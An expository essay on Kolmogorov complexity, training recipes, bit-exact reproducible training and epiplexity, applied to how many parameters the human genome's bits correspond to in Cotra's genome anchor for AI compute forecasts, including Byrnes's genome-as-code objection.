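The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, because the program needs only the pattern and a count. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even 10 bits shorter than the string.

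The length depends on the machine that runs the program. If one machine runs Python and another runs C, a program for the first also works on the second once we add a Python interpreter. Complexities on the two machines therefore differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. A 10-megabyte interpreter takes 80 million bits, which is negligible next to the 128 billion bits of an 8-billion-parameter model but far more than the 870 bits of Shaw and colleagues' hand-set parity network. We also have to choose the machine before looking at the string, because a machine with a particular network built in could output that network from a one-bit program.

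No program can calculate K(x) for every string. Any program that outputs x gives an upper limit on K(x), but lower limits are nearly impossible to prove. For any fixed set of axioms, there is a number L such that no proof can show that a particular string has complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that on typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So although a large language model's weights probably have a complexity in the billions of bits, we shouldn't expect anyone to prove it.

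### The recipe bound

Running a fixed program on an input can't produce anything much more complex than the program and the input together. Applied to a deterministic training run, this gives

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

The code includes the network's design, the learning rates and the exact rules of arithmetic. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the parts together. If the receiver already has the data, we can use the conditional complexity K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y:

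K(weights | data) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + c

### What bit-exact reproduction requires

The bound applies only if repeating a training run reproduces every bit of the weights, and ordinary training doesn't do that. The main obstacle is that computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In BF16, adding them from left to right gives 0.2001953125, the closest available value to 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives 0.201171875.

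Processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads. The order of addition can vary with the type of processor, the size of the batch or which thread finishes first, and this slightly changes the result. These small differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

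Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* why a fixed seed and a "deterministic" setting aren't enough. PyTorch, a common training library, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. A driver update can change the last bits of a result even when the program stays the same. DeepSeek did the extra work to make the training of its V4 model deterministic from end to end, partly by having each processor core keep its own running total and then adding the totals in a fixed order.

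Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further in *OPEN-1B* and trained a language model so that every step gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. They had to specify several details that programmers usually leave to the machine.

- **Order of addition.** Every sum follows one fixed order, both within a processor and across the 48 processors of the cluster.
- **Multiply-and-add.** Some chips round once when computing a × b + c and others round twice, so the code always rounds twice.
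- **Tiny numbers.** Apple's graphics processors turn numbers extremely close to zero into exactly zero, so the code does the same on every machine.
- **Random numbers.** Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, however many processors share the work.
- **Data order.** The seed and the list of files fix the order of the training text, whatever the size of the cluster.

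All this made training about five times slower than an ordinary PyTorch version on the same cluster. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps so anyone can replay a step on a single computer and check the result, though replaying the whole run that way isn't feasible.

A recipe can still describe the exact weights from a run that isn't reproducible, but the sender must add a record of every choice that the code and seed leave open, such as the order in which threads finished. Without that record, the receiver gets a different network that should be about as good. Reproducing the weights exactly therefore matters for restoring the file, but much less for restoring the network's abilities. Exact reproduction also matters for the prequential code, because the sender and receiver must have identical networks after every step.

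### Self-play on a board game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess at a superhuman level without any human games. It played against itself and trained on the results. The training data are therefore an output of the program, and the data term in the bound disappears:

K(weights) ≤ K(rules and training code) + K(seed) + c

Finzi and colleagues describe the rules and the learning algorithm as simple, while the weights take up megabytes and training took thousands of hours on Google's AI processors. If we assume the rules and code fit into 100 kilobytes, the recipe takes 800,000 bits, compared with 8 million for each megabyte of weights. The original run probably wasn't reproducible bit for bit, so the 800,000-bit figure applies to a deterministic version of it.

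### A language model

The Open-1B model from Donaghy and colleagues has 1.61 billion parameters, stored in BF16, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a fixed-length code needs 17 bits per token. Encoding the text with the model's own predictions lowers this to about 3.7 bits, the model's final loss on held-out text (2.58 nats). The table uses Xu's rough figure of 10 to 12 bits per parameter for lossless compression of the weights. The training code is assumed to be 10 megabytes.

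| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Training text, plain code | 6.8 trillion |
| Training text, compressed with the model's predictions | About 1.5 trillion |
| Weights, BF16 file | 26 billion |
| Weights, compressed losslessly | 16 to 19 billion |
| Code and seed | 80 million |

For a receiver without the text, the recipe is useless as a compressed file because it takes more than 900 bits per parameter, while sending the weights directly takes 16. Better text compression wouldn't solve this, because the text would have to shrink to about 0.04 bits per token to match the compressed weights, a hundredth of what Open-1B achieves.

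The recipe takes 0.05 bits per parameter for a receiver who already has the text. The receiver doesn't need Open-1B's own training files, only the four public collections the text comes from, because simple rules determine which documents to keep. An arbitrary order of the corpus's 332 million documents would take about 8.9 billion bits to specify, a third of the size of the weights file, but Open-1B's order is pseudorandom and takes only a seed, 42.

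For a language model, K(weights) is therefore much larger than K(weights | data). The two are nearly equal for a model trained by self-play, because anyone with the code can generate the data.

The low conditional figure means that the text, code and seed determine almost everything in the weights. It doesn't mean that the network has learned most of the text, or that every digit of its weights is useful. The last digit of a weight may reflect only the order in which two documents appeared, but it still follows from the data and the seed.

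The size of the text also says little about how much there is to learn from it. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, point out that the complexity of a large dataset of independent samples splits into two parts:

K(data) = K(p) + K(data | p)

Here p is the distribution that the samples come from. A language model ideally learns p, the regularities of the language and of the world it describes. Most of the 1.5 trillion bits belong to the other term, which specifies the particular sentences people wrote. The recipe has to include both terms because the receiver can't repeat the exact run without the exact text.

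### The work that a short recipe leaves out

A receiver who has the recipe must still run the training to get the network. Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 32,000 processor-hours. By the usual approximation, training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and running the model takes 2. Rebuilding the weights therefore requires as much computation as generating 1.2 trillion tokens with the finished model.

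Kolmogorov complexity does not count this work. Open-1B was trained for 80,957 steps, and 17 bits are enough to specify any one of them. A receiver with the text could therefore get the random starting weights, the finished weights or the weights at any step in between from recipes that differ by about 17 bits. If the recipe were the network's true information content, almost a month of training would have added at most 17 bits.

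Several older measures take running time into account. Levin complexity, for example, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Open-1B's training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, whose logarithm is 72, so the penalty for the whole run is only about 72 bits.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity instead counts only programs that finish within t steps. If t is even slightly shorter than the training run, the recipe no longer qualifies and the best known description is again the compressed file, so the estimate can jump from 80 million bits to 16 billion or more.

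Logical depth, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce a string. A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. AlphaZero's weights are presumably deep, because their short recipe takes a very long time to run. Depth captures the value of that work, but it is measured in steps rather than bits, so it doesn't give a figure in bits per parameter.

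### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues take a different approach and ask how much structure a learner with limited computation can find in data. Let P be a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset and can also generate samples, both within T steps. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

This is the total description length again, with the program's length |P| as the model term and the average code length of the data X as the data term. For P*, the two terms have names of their own:

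epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to the best model allowed by a time limit. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks and estimate the networks' description lengths from training, mainly with the code of Qiu and colleagues. Their time limit covers both training the network and running it on the data.

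A pseudorandom generator shows how this differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a secure generator expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code. Its time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is also low, because the generator is fast. But a learner without the seed can't predict the output in any reasonable time, and Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

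The same distinction applies to the memorization experiments. If the random sequences come from a pseudorandom generator, as they usually do on a computer, a network that has memorized billions of bits can be described by a training recipe a few pages long. The measured capacity still holds for anyone who doesn't know the seed and has to get the sequences from the network.

Epiplexity can also exceed the complexity of the process that made the data, as with the 8-bit grid rules. Finzi and colleagues found the same in tasks that require inference.

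In one experiment, a program applies a fixed rule four times to a random string of 32 zeros and ones, then shows the learner the result and all but a few of the starting digits. Generating the data is easy, but predicting the result is harder because the learner has to work out the hidden digits from the parts of the result it has already seen. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first while the reader has to infer who it was. As more digits were hidden, epiplexity rose and the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially.

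A second version used random sequences built from eight symbols, with a table giving the chance that one symbol follows another. The network saw part of the table and had to infer the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the table was missing, because the network then had to learn both to read the table and to estimate the missing entries, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimating.

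The order of the data also affects how much structure a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. The Kolmogorov complexity of the two versions differs by at most a constant, because a short program can convert one into the other. With enough computation, however, the networks learned more structure when the position came first, although the games were also harder to predict. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one trained on position-first games was better at judging which side was ahead.

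More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In an experiment with a simple rule applied repeatedly to a grid, networks with little computation had to learn many shortcuts, such as how moving shapes behave when they collide. Above a certain compute budget, applying the rule step by step worked better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon for natural data. They suggest that with vastly more computation, a much shorter program might model even natural data, perhaps by simulating the laws of physics, but no real observer could run it.

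Epiplexity counts shortcuts, methods of inference and other learned regularities that a learner needs only because it can't run or reverse the process that generated the data. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include them if a short program could generate the data without them.

The theory is less developed than the experiments. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than their estimates for real text. The estimates also depend on the kinds of network they tried. Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, not how useful that structure is for any particular task.

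### Who receives the description

Whether the recipe is the "true" information content depends on what the receiver has and what they want to do. The table compares three receivers who all want the trained network.

| Receiver | AlphaZero-like network | Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Has unlimited computing power and the training text | Rules, code and seed | Code and seed, about 80 million bits |
| Has unlimited computing power but no training text | Rules, code and seed | Compressed weights, 16 to 19 billion bits |
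| Has to run the network at once | The weights | The weights, about 17 billion bits |

To run Open-1B immediately, a receiver needs only 8 bits for each of the 1.08 billion weights in its main layers, because the model rounds those weights to 8 bits whenever it uses them. Each of the other weights needs 16 bits. Further compression would lower the total, as long as the weights could be unpacked quickly.

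For Open-1B without the text, the table gives the shortest description anyone could write today. The true Kolmogorov complexity may be much lower, but no one knows how to find the shorter program. If the receiver can train a network and accepts one with similar abilities, the code of Qiu and colleagues should need far fewer bits than the file. It would presumably need more than their figure of about 1 bit per parameter, because Open-1B trained on about 250 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

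Extra knowledge can reduce epiplexity in the same way. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a model can learn a great deal from a simulator of financial crises if it sees only the simulated prices, but that the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code.

The recipe is therefore a valid upper limit on the information needed to rebuild the weights, but only for a receiver who has the same data and can run the training. It is arguably better as a measure of what researchers had to design. That could matter for the genome anchor, because the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the genome resembles a learning algorithm. If so, its closest counterpart is the recipe's code rather than the trained weights.

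The length of the code doesn't give a fixed number of bits per parameter, though. A programmer can double the width of every layer by changing one number, which roughly quadruples the number of weights in the layers but adds about one bit to the code.

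## Converting genomic bits into parameter counts

Cotra divides 6 billion genomic bits by 8 to get 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Measurements on trained networks give other divisors, mostly smaller ones, which yield more parameters. Even the smallest raises the anchor's training computation only about fivefold. The choice of divisor matters far less than whether the size of the genome can determine a parameter count at all.

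### The conversion table

The conversion is a single division:

parameters = genomic bits / bits per parameter

| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Measure | Question it answers | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.75 × 10⁸ | BF16 storage | How much space does a weight take up in the file? | 1.7 × 10³³ |
| 8 | 7.5 × 10⁸ | One parameter per byte | None (a convention) | 3 × 10³³ |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | Rounding after training | How coarsely can we store a finished model that still passes most tests? | 5.2 × 10³³ |
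| 3.6 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | Memorized random sequences | How much patternless text can a network store? | 5.7 × 10³³ |
| 2 | 3 × 10⁹ | Memorized facts | How much can a network store about facts it has seen 1,000 times? | 9.1 × 10³³ |
| 1 | 6 × 10⁹ | Description length | How many bits does it take to send a network trained on 20 tokens per parameter? | 1.6 × 10³⁴ |

The last column scales Cotra's median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP by P^0.8, because the anchor's data requirement grows at that rate.

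Most of these rates could easily change. Four bits per parameter preserve most benchmark scores, but preserving a model's next-token probabilities takes 5 to 6.5. The 2-bit rate for storing facts falls to 1 bit if the network sees each fact only 100 times. The 1-bit description length comes from networks trained on fairly little text, and a network trained for longer presumably holds more per parameter. Eight bits is within the range, but no measurement supports it over the other values.

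P in the anchor's formula stands for what training has to find, so the closest match among the rows is description length, which measures what training put into the network. Most of the 16 bits in a BF16 weight record noise. The two memorization rates describe networks packed with arbitrary data, which is probably not what DNA contributes to intelligence. However, description length falls as networks grow, so it isn't a constant either.

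### Measuring the genome by the same standard

The 6 billion bits are the genome's storage size, counting 2 bits for every base pair, whether or not a change there would affect the animal. The matching figure for a network is its storage size, 16 bits per weight, which gives 375 million parameters. If we count only the bits a network needs to keep working, we should also leave out base pairs that could change without harm. Dividing the full 6 billion by 2 or 1 bits per weight mixes the two standards and probably makes the parameter count too high.

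If, for illustration, only 10 percent of the genome counts, that leaves 600 million bits, which convert to 75 million parameters at 8 bits each, 300 million at 2 bits and 600 million at 1 bit. Even the lowest rate in the table then gives fewer parameters than Cotra's 750 million. At r bits per parameter, her figure stays the same if r/8 of the genome counts, which is a quarter at 2 bits and an eighth at 1 bit. So a correction that she mentions in a footnote but doesn't estimate could cancel or outweigh the entire effect of changing the exchange rate.

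A person inherits two copies of the genome, but the second adds only about 40 million bits, less than 1 percent of the total, because the copies differ at only about one position in a thousand. Recording where they differ takes about 0.011 bits per position in the genome, and recording the differences themselves adds a little more.

### Effect on the forecast

Using 2 bits per parameter instead of 8 multiplies the parameter count P by 4 and training computation by 4^0.8, or 3.0. Using 1 bit multiplies computation by 8^0.8, or 5.3. If the exponent α is 1 instead of 0.8, as many theoretical results imply, the computation multipliers are 4 and 8. If α is 1.39, the highest of the experimental estimates, they are about 7 and 18.

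Cotra's own uncertainty about P is much larger. She allows it to be a thousand times higher or lower, which changes training computation by a factor of about 250 in either direction. Training computation is also proportional to episode length, which she allows to range from 1 to 32 subjective years. The longest episode is 5.7 times the middle of that range (on a logarithmic scale), so switching to 1 bit per parameter has about the same effect as assuming the longest episode instead of the middle one.

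Episode length may be even less certain than this range implies. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that it is unusable in practice for estimating the computation needed for a transformative model. Episode length is hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning (training on easier tasks first) can save computation in ways the formula doesn't account for.

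Cotra also sketches a different way to average over episode lengths. Suppose training spends a share q of its data on the shortest tasks, the same share of the remaining data on the next shortest, and so on, with task lengths running from 1 second up to about 32 years. The average episode then lasts 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2, but 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The choice of q can therefore change training computation by a factor of about 150,000, and there is little evidence about what q should be.

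We can convert the multipliers into delays using growth rates from Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which includes the benefit of better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. A threefold increase in the requirement takes 10 months to make up at the assumed rate and about 6 months at the actual rate. A 5.3-fold increase takes 16 months at the assumed rate and about 8 months at the actual rate.

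These delays apply only to the genome anchor, which has a tenth of the weight in the forecast, so no rate in the table could change the combined forecast by much. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model's estimates would barely change if we dropped every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days.

The exchange rate does matter for the mouse test, Cotra's main evidence against the anchor. The test relies on a genome-sized model needing much less compute to train than an ordinary network of 3 × 10⁹ parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the mouse genome also converts to 3 × 10⁹ parameters, so both networks need the same compute under the same data formula, and the test can't distinguish between the hypotheses. At 1 bit, the genome would convert to more parameters than the ordinary network has, so it wouldn't reduce training compute for an animal this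 small.

### Whether the two kinds of bit are interchangeable

A string of bits specifies something only in combination with a decoder. For a file of weights, the decoder is the hardware and the architecture, which determines what each number multiplies. For DNA, the decoder is a living cell, and then a growing embryo in a suitable environment. The same 6 billion bits could therefore specify very different things as weights than as DNA.

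In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, changing the decoder changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. Here, that constant would include the length of a program that simulates a cell and its development into a brain. Nobody has written such a program, so we don't know whether it would be small compared with 6 billion bits. The theorem also places no limit on running time. A short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to grow a brain would satisfy it, but would not help estimate how much compute training requires.

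Experiments with random subspaces give some idea of how much the decoder can matter. On the same images, Li and colleagues' convolutional networks needed only about a third as many trained values as their fully connected ones. Convolutional networks are built to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears, so they have less to learn. Changing the architecture alone can therefore change the number of trained values by a factor of about 3, nearly as much as the factor of 4 between 8 bits per parameter and 2. An embryo and a graphics processor presumably differ much more as decoders than these two architectures do.

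Many genes also specify the machinery that reads DNA, copies it and keeps cells alive, whereas a neural network's parameter count excludes its chips and software. Including the software would hardly change the result, because 10 megabytes of training code is only 80 million bits, or 1.3 percent of the genome. Excluding the genes for cell maintenance could change it more.

Genomic bits may still correspond roughly to parameter counts. But a single number can describe that correspondence only if we specify the decoding architecture, and the anchor depends on one that nobody has designed.

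### Whether data needs follow parameters or information

The constants in the anchor's data formula come from ordinary networks, whose weights have 16 or 32 bits. The formula gives the number of examples such a network needs, but it doesn't show whether that number depends on how many adjustable values the network has or on how much information they hold after training. The two rise together in ordinary networks, but using the anchor requires separating them.

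If information is the cause, the conversion should use the number of bits each parameter held in networks like those the formula is based on. With the constants Cotra uses in one example, a network of 6 billion parameters needs about 19 data points per parameter. Qiu and colleagues estimate that language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter hold about 1 bit per parameter. The consistent rate would then be 1 bit per parameter, and the genome should count as about 6 billion parameters. This is only a rough check, because it makes the strong assumption that a token and a life lasting several subjective years are equivalent as data points.

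We can also estimate compute without using parameter counts. Under natural selection, a genome gains information from which animals survive and reproduce. If each life gives one yes-or-no result, it supplies at most 1 bit, so 6 billion bits take at least 6 billion lives. At 5 subjective years per life and 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, those lives take about 10³⁴ FLOP, three times Cotra's median. Her median implies about 2 billion data points, so each would have to supply 3 bits. That is possible for an artificial system, because its designers can give it much more informative feedback than life or death.

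The evidence on this premise is mixed. Guarantees about generalization depend on description length per training example, not on parameter count. This favours measuring information, but the guarantees apply only after training has reached a low loss. On the parity task, ordinary training settled on weights that took 2.8 million bits to describe, although 870 bits would have been enough. Shuvaev and colleagues generated a network from 322 times fewer stored numbers but saw no reduction in the number of distinct training examples needed. The amount of data that gradient descent needs seems to depend on the space it searches as well as on the length of the shortest solution in that space.

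The 4-bit row also poses a problem because it describes a network that engineers compressed after training. Training takes more bits than storage. In Bonin's small models, a weight that ended up with 1 bit needed about 5 to 9 bits during training. A conversion based on training would therefore use more bits per parameter than one based on storage.

Evolution may have had a similar reserve in the frequencies of genetic variants across a population, which a count of the bits in one genome leaves out. A single genome either has a variant at some position or doesn't, but the variant's frequency in the population can rise gradually, for example from 3 percent to 60 percent. These frequencies accumulate small changes, much as the full-precision copy of each weight does in quantization-aware training.

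### Byrnes's objection

The deepest objection is about what the genome should be compared with. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) proposes a "genome = code" analogy, using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| In humans | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
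| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

This table has no row for evolution because engineers fill that role for neural networks. The genome corresponds to the learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. The synapses of an adult brain correspond to the trained weights.

Byrnes supports this by comparing sizes. The genome is less than a gigabyte, and only part of it could encode knowledge, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes infers that people must learn almost everything they know. After a reader's correction, Byrnes added that the number of synapses isn't the same as the amount of stored information, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. But the conclusion holds even at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, because the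 neocortex would still hold about 17 times as many bits as the genome.

If this analogy is right, the size of the genome doesn't determine the parameter count. It limits only the length of the code, which hardly depends on the size of the network. P would have to be estimated from the number of synapses instead. One parameter per synapse gives at least 10¹⁴, about 130,000 times the genome anchor's figure and close to the 3 × 10¹⁴ of the neural network anchors.

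That doesn't mean training would need more computation. In a later post, *Brain-Inspired AGI and the Lifetime Anchor*, Byrnes supposes that researchers work out the brain's learning algorithm and that it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks. There would then be no reason to expect it to follow their scaling laws for data. It might learn from about as much experience as a person gets, which takes around 10²⁴ FLOP, or about one three-billionth of the genome anchor's median. Under these assumptions, Byrnes gives at least a 25 percent chance that training would cost less than $10 million. He doesn't try to show in the post that the assumptions are true.

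The objection also depends on engineers designing the learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that need little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can run for weeks on a large cluster but rest on a few simple principles. Each trial would probably take weeks or months if it had to build an understanding of the world from nothing. A search could then complete only a few dozen trials, enough to tune some settings but not to invent an algorithm.

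Byrnes thinks the comparison with evolution could work in one case, if training produced a model that already contained a great deal of knowledge and could keep adding to it without further training. Byrnes considers this unlikely and calls it the weakest part of the argument. The more knowledge a model starts with, the less training favors the ability to learn. This problem did not arise in evolution because the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, partly fit the description of such a model because it contained a lot of knowledge and could learn some things from its prompt. Byrnes doubted that it could keep learning indefinitely, partly because it could process only a limited amount of text at once.

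The anchor might still hold if the genome is compared with a network's weights and the synapses with its working memory, but the memory would then have to be much larger than the weights. Language models keep a growing memory of the text they have read, called the KV cache. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* mentions a comparison between 320 kilobytes of this cache and a model with 70 billion parameters. If each token adds 320 kilobytes, the cache outgrows the model's 140 gigabytes of weights after about 430,000 tokens. The cache would need more than 50 billion tokens to match the brain's ratio of synapses to genomic bytes.

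Even then, the comparison would be misleading, because most of those 320 kilobytes are not new information. A token takes only about 17 bits to specify, and a computer can rebuild the cache from the tokens and the weights. A large working memory is possible, but existing language models are not good examples of a small set of weights directing a much larger store of learned knowledge.

### The case for a search over compact genomes

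Defenders of the anchor can reply that natural selection did search among genomes and found a very good learner. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models this search mathematically, with evolution adjusting a network's starting weights and learning rule between generations. Grimmer shows that the path of a lineage under mutation and selection is formally equivalent to noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, which is ordinary gradient training with the sign reversed and random noise added.

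Grimmer adds a simple model of childhood in which every failure at a task carries some risk of death. The log-probability of surviving childhood is the sum of the log-probabilities of surviving each step, so selection favours networks that learn quickly from the beginning. MAML++, an existing machine-learning method, maximizes the same kind of sum, so researchers already have a method for something like evolution's search, at least in this simplified setting.

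This picture falls between Cotra's and Byrnes's. The genome specifies a learning rule, as Byrnes says, but also a starting state that may include innate abilities. For example, Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some idea of what faces look like or how edges separate objects. Engineers could write the rule by hand and still have to find the starting state by training.

Grimmer also disputes that people should write the learning rule, citing the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" that general methods that benefit from more computation eventually beat hand-coded expertise. Standard training still uses a learning rule that people wrote. If the lesson applies there too, search should eventually produce better rules than engineers can. Byrnes would presumably reply that such a search would take too much computation. The formal equivalence doesn't settle this, because it concerns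 the direction of each step, not the number of steps the search needs.

It also doesn't show that evolution can search over a small number of values. In Grimmer's model, evolution can adjust every starting weight separately, so it has to find at least as many values as the network has weights. Compressing those values to the size of a genome requires an additional mechanism, such as the small generators that Shuvaev and colleagues trained.

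Evolution's search also took an enormous amount of computation. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 30 million times higher than her genome anchor. She expects researchers to do better than natural selection, because the number of animals depended on what their environment could support rather than on what an efficient search required, and because survival is a very noisy signal of ability. For the genome anchor to be right, avoiding such inefficiencies would have to reduce the computation by about the same factor. Evolution's success shows that a compact genome exists, but it doesn't show that researchers could find one with so little computation.

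The amount of data evolution used depends on what we count as a data point. Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of parents and children has heard about 730 billion words over the past 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. That is more than twice the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. If each life is one data point, as the genome anchor assumes, the same line supplies about 4,000 data points, at 25 years per generation.

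### What is left of the looser reading

Cotra's second reading avoids much of Byrnes's objection. It assumes an ordinary, very large network, whose weights can still correspond to synapses, and uses the genome only to limit how much of the training has to consist of long episodes. Byrnes's analogy gives this reading some support, because if the genome contains a learning algorithm and little knowledge, then its size is an upper limit on what selection had to test over whole lifetimes.

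Cotra and Byrnes still disagree about whether training must discover that algorithm. If engineers can write it, the long episodes may be unnecessary. Otherwise, the relevant rate is the number of long episodes per genomic bit, which nobody has measured. The rates in the table describe whole networks, so they don't directly apply to the part of a network that handles long-term behaviour.

Progress since 2020 gives some reason to think that the genome overstates the need for long episodes. Astral Codex Ten reported in February 2026 that AI systems could handle many tasks that take people hours, and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. It also called it unlikely that a transformative system needs a horizon of years, because most human projects are shorter or can be split up. However, the length of a task isn't the length of a training episode. If a model can do a day's work after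 training mostly on shorter episodes, skills are transferring from short tasks to long ones, and fewer long episodes are needed than the genome's size would allow.

One explanation is imitation. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that today's models aren't like animals, because developers train them to imitate people and the data people have put on the internet. Text can record plans that took years to carry out, along with their results. A model may be able to learn from these records without going through similar episodes itself, which evolution could not do.

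Published weights for the anchor range from Cotra's 10 percent to Shah's zero. Shah treated the looser reading of the anchor as fairly weak evidence about how to divide weight among the short, medium and long neural network anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the biological anchors in general and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant.

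Astral Codex Ten reaches no verdict on the method as a whole. The highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, which may mean averaging several anchors worked as intended, or may have been luck.
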